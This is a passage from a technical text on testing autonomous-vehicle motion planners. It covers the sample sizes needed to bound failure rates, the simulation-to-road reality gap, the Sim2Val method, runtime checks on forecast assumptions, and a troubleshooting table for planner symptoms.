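Thirty thousand runs of 15 seconds each amount to 125 hours of driving, which is feasible in simulation. If two cars each take 0.1 seconds per plan, one processor would need about 250 hours, but several could share the work. A test designed to tolerate one failure would need about 47,400 runs for the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

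### From the simulator to the road

A large simulation study gives a precise failure rate in the simulator, but the rate on the road may differ. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of this difference. Tests miss real failures when the simulator is too easy, and produce failures that would never occur on the road when its faults are unrealistic. The review cites evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly reappear on the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system.

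Lambertenghi and colleagues classify tests by which of six parts are real: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, localisation, the vehicle's motion, and the computer that runs the controller. A test described as "on a real vehicle" may have only one or two real parts. Only 61 of the 235 studies they examined reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

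Running the same encounters on the road and in simulation can show how far to trust the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use such pairs to estimate average road performance with fewer road tests. With $n$ paired encounters, $k$ extra simulated ones and a correlation of $\rho$ between the simulated and road results, the variance of the estimate falls to a fraction

$$1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2$$

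of its value with road data alone. For example, with 100 pairs, 10,000 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.9, the estimate is about as precise as one from 500 road tests. With a correlation of 0.3, it is worth only about 110.

The method suits frequent measurements such as the smallest time to collision. Luo and colleagues stress that rare events and known failure modes need separate tests. If the 100 paired runs contain no collisions, they cannot show whether the simulator predicts collisions correctly.

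### Checking the assumptions while driving

Tests before deployment cannot cover every driver, so the car should also check its assumptions as it drives. Batkovic and colleagues plotted the collision constraint over time in their two simulations with a hidden pedestrian, and the plots show when the forecast condition failed in the unsafe run. A car can use two checks to look for such failures in real time.

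The first check is whether each agent is inside every region that earlier forecasts gave for the present moment. A newly detected pedestrian fails it if the forecasts had treated that place as empty. The second is whether the stored plan still satisfies the newest constraints. In the earlier notation, this means

$$g_{n|k+1}(x_{n|k},u_{n|k})\le0$$

for every remaining time $n$ in the plan.

The team has to decide in advance how the car responds to each failure. If an agent leaves its region but the stored plan still passes, the car can keep following that plan, widen the limits for that agent and stop relying on it to yield. If the stored plan fails and no other plan passes, the guarantee no longer holds, and the car needs an emergency rule that considers swerving and clearing the crossing as well as braking.

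These checks often come too late to prevent a collision. One example is the earlier follower with a 1-metre gap, whose leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared instead of the assumed 5. If the measured speed can be wrong by 0.5 metres per second, the follower needs about 0.17 seconds to confirm that the leader has exceeded the limit. By then the follower is already braking as hard as it can and cannot make up the distance it lacks.

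The checks help more if the car makes them before it commits to a manoeuvre. For example, the designer can require the car to stop before a crossing, while it still can, unless the other car has already slowed as expected. The other driver might speed up again, so this rule reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

If a probabilistic margin is expected to fail in 5% of encounters, about five failures in 100 encounters are normal. Eleven or more would occur only about 1% of the time, so that many is a good reason to return to a larger margin and recalibrate. The team should also test the checks by inserting false positions and late plans in simulation.

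### Symptoms and likely causes

Kim's review of earlier work offers explanations for two common symptoms, oscillation and gridlock. Agents can oscillate when abrupt control changes combine with delayed perception. Gridlock can persist when the standstill is stable, so that all the agents return to it after one moves slightly.

| Symptom | Likely causes | How to narrow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden infeasibility | A jump in the forecast, a missing terminal set or a solver failure | Test the shifted old plan against the new constraints. If it passes, suspect the solver. |
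| Oscillating passing order | Two orders with similar costs, or delayed perception | Fix the order for one run, then remove the delay in another. |
| Gridlock | No agreed order, or a safe set that includes the crossing | Give one car priority. If both cars still stop in the crossing, inspect the safe set. |
| Over-caution | Limits that are too wide, duplicate margins or a terminal cost that undervalues progress | Give the planner the other car's true future path in simulation and remove the margins. If the car still waits, inspect the cost. |
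| Late solutions | Too many constraints, a poor initial guess or a slow network | Compare solve times in empty and crowded scenes, with and without the network. |
| A collision although every problem had a solution | Slack, late detection or motion between time steps | Check the slack first, then when the car detected the other agent. |

### Questions to ask about a published claim

The table applies eight questions to the recursive feasibility theorem in the 2023 paper by Batkovic and colleagues and to Kim's intersection study.

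| Question | Theorem | Simulation study |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | If the first planning problem has a solution, every later one does too, and the car satisfies all its constraints. | The learned terminal cost keeps planners feasible more often than a naive one and avoids gridlock. |
| What must the other agents do? | Stay within their predicted regions, even when hidden, and not hit a stopped car. | Run the same controller and share their plans without delay. |
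| What must be true of the ego car? | Its model is exact, and it finds each plan in time. | Its model is exact, and it has time for solves that average up to 0.10 seconds. |
| Can the planner violate the collision constraint? | Not in the theorem. The unsafe simulation allowed it for a penalty. | Not according to the forecast, but the forecast can be wrong. |
| What happens if there is no plan? | This cannot happen under the assumptions. | A backup controller brakes, with no proof that it will stop in time. |
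| How much independent evidence is there? | A proof, two simulations of one scene and a published track run. | 100 starts in each of eight scenarios, all from rest. |
| What is the comparison? | The same controller without an allowance for hidden pedestrians. | A naive cost that ignores giving way, used by both cars. |
| Which parts were real? | The car, its motion and its GPS in the track run. The pedestrians were simulated. | None. |
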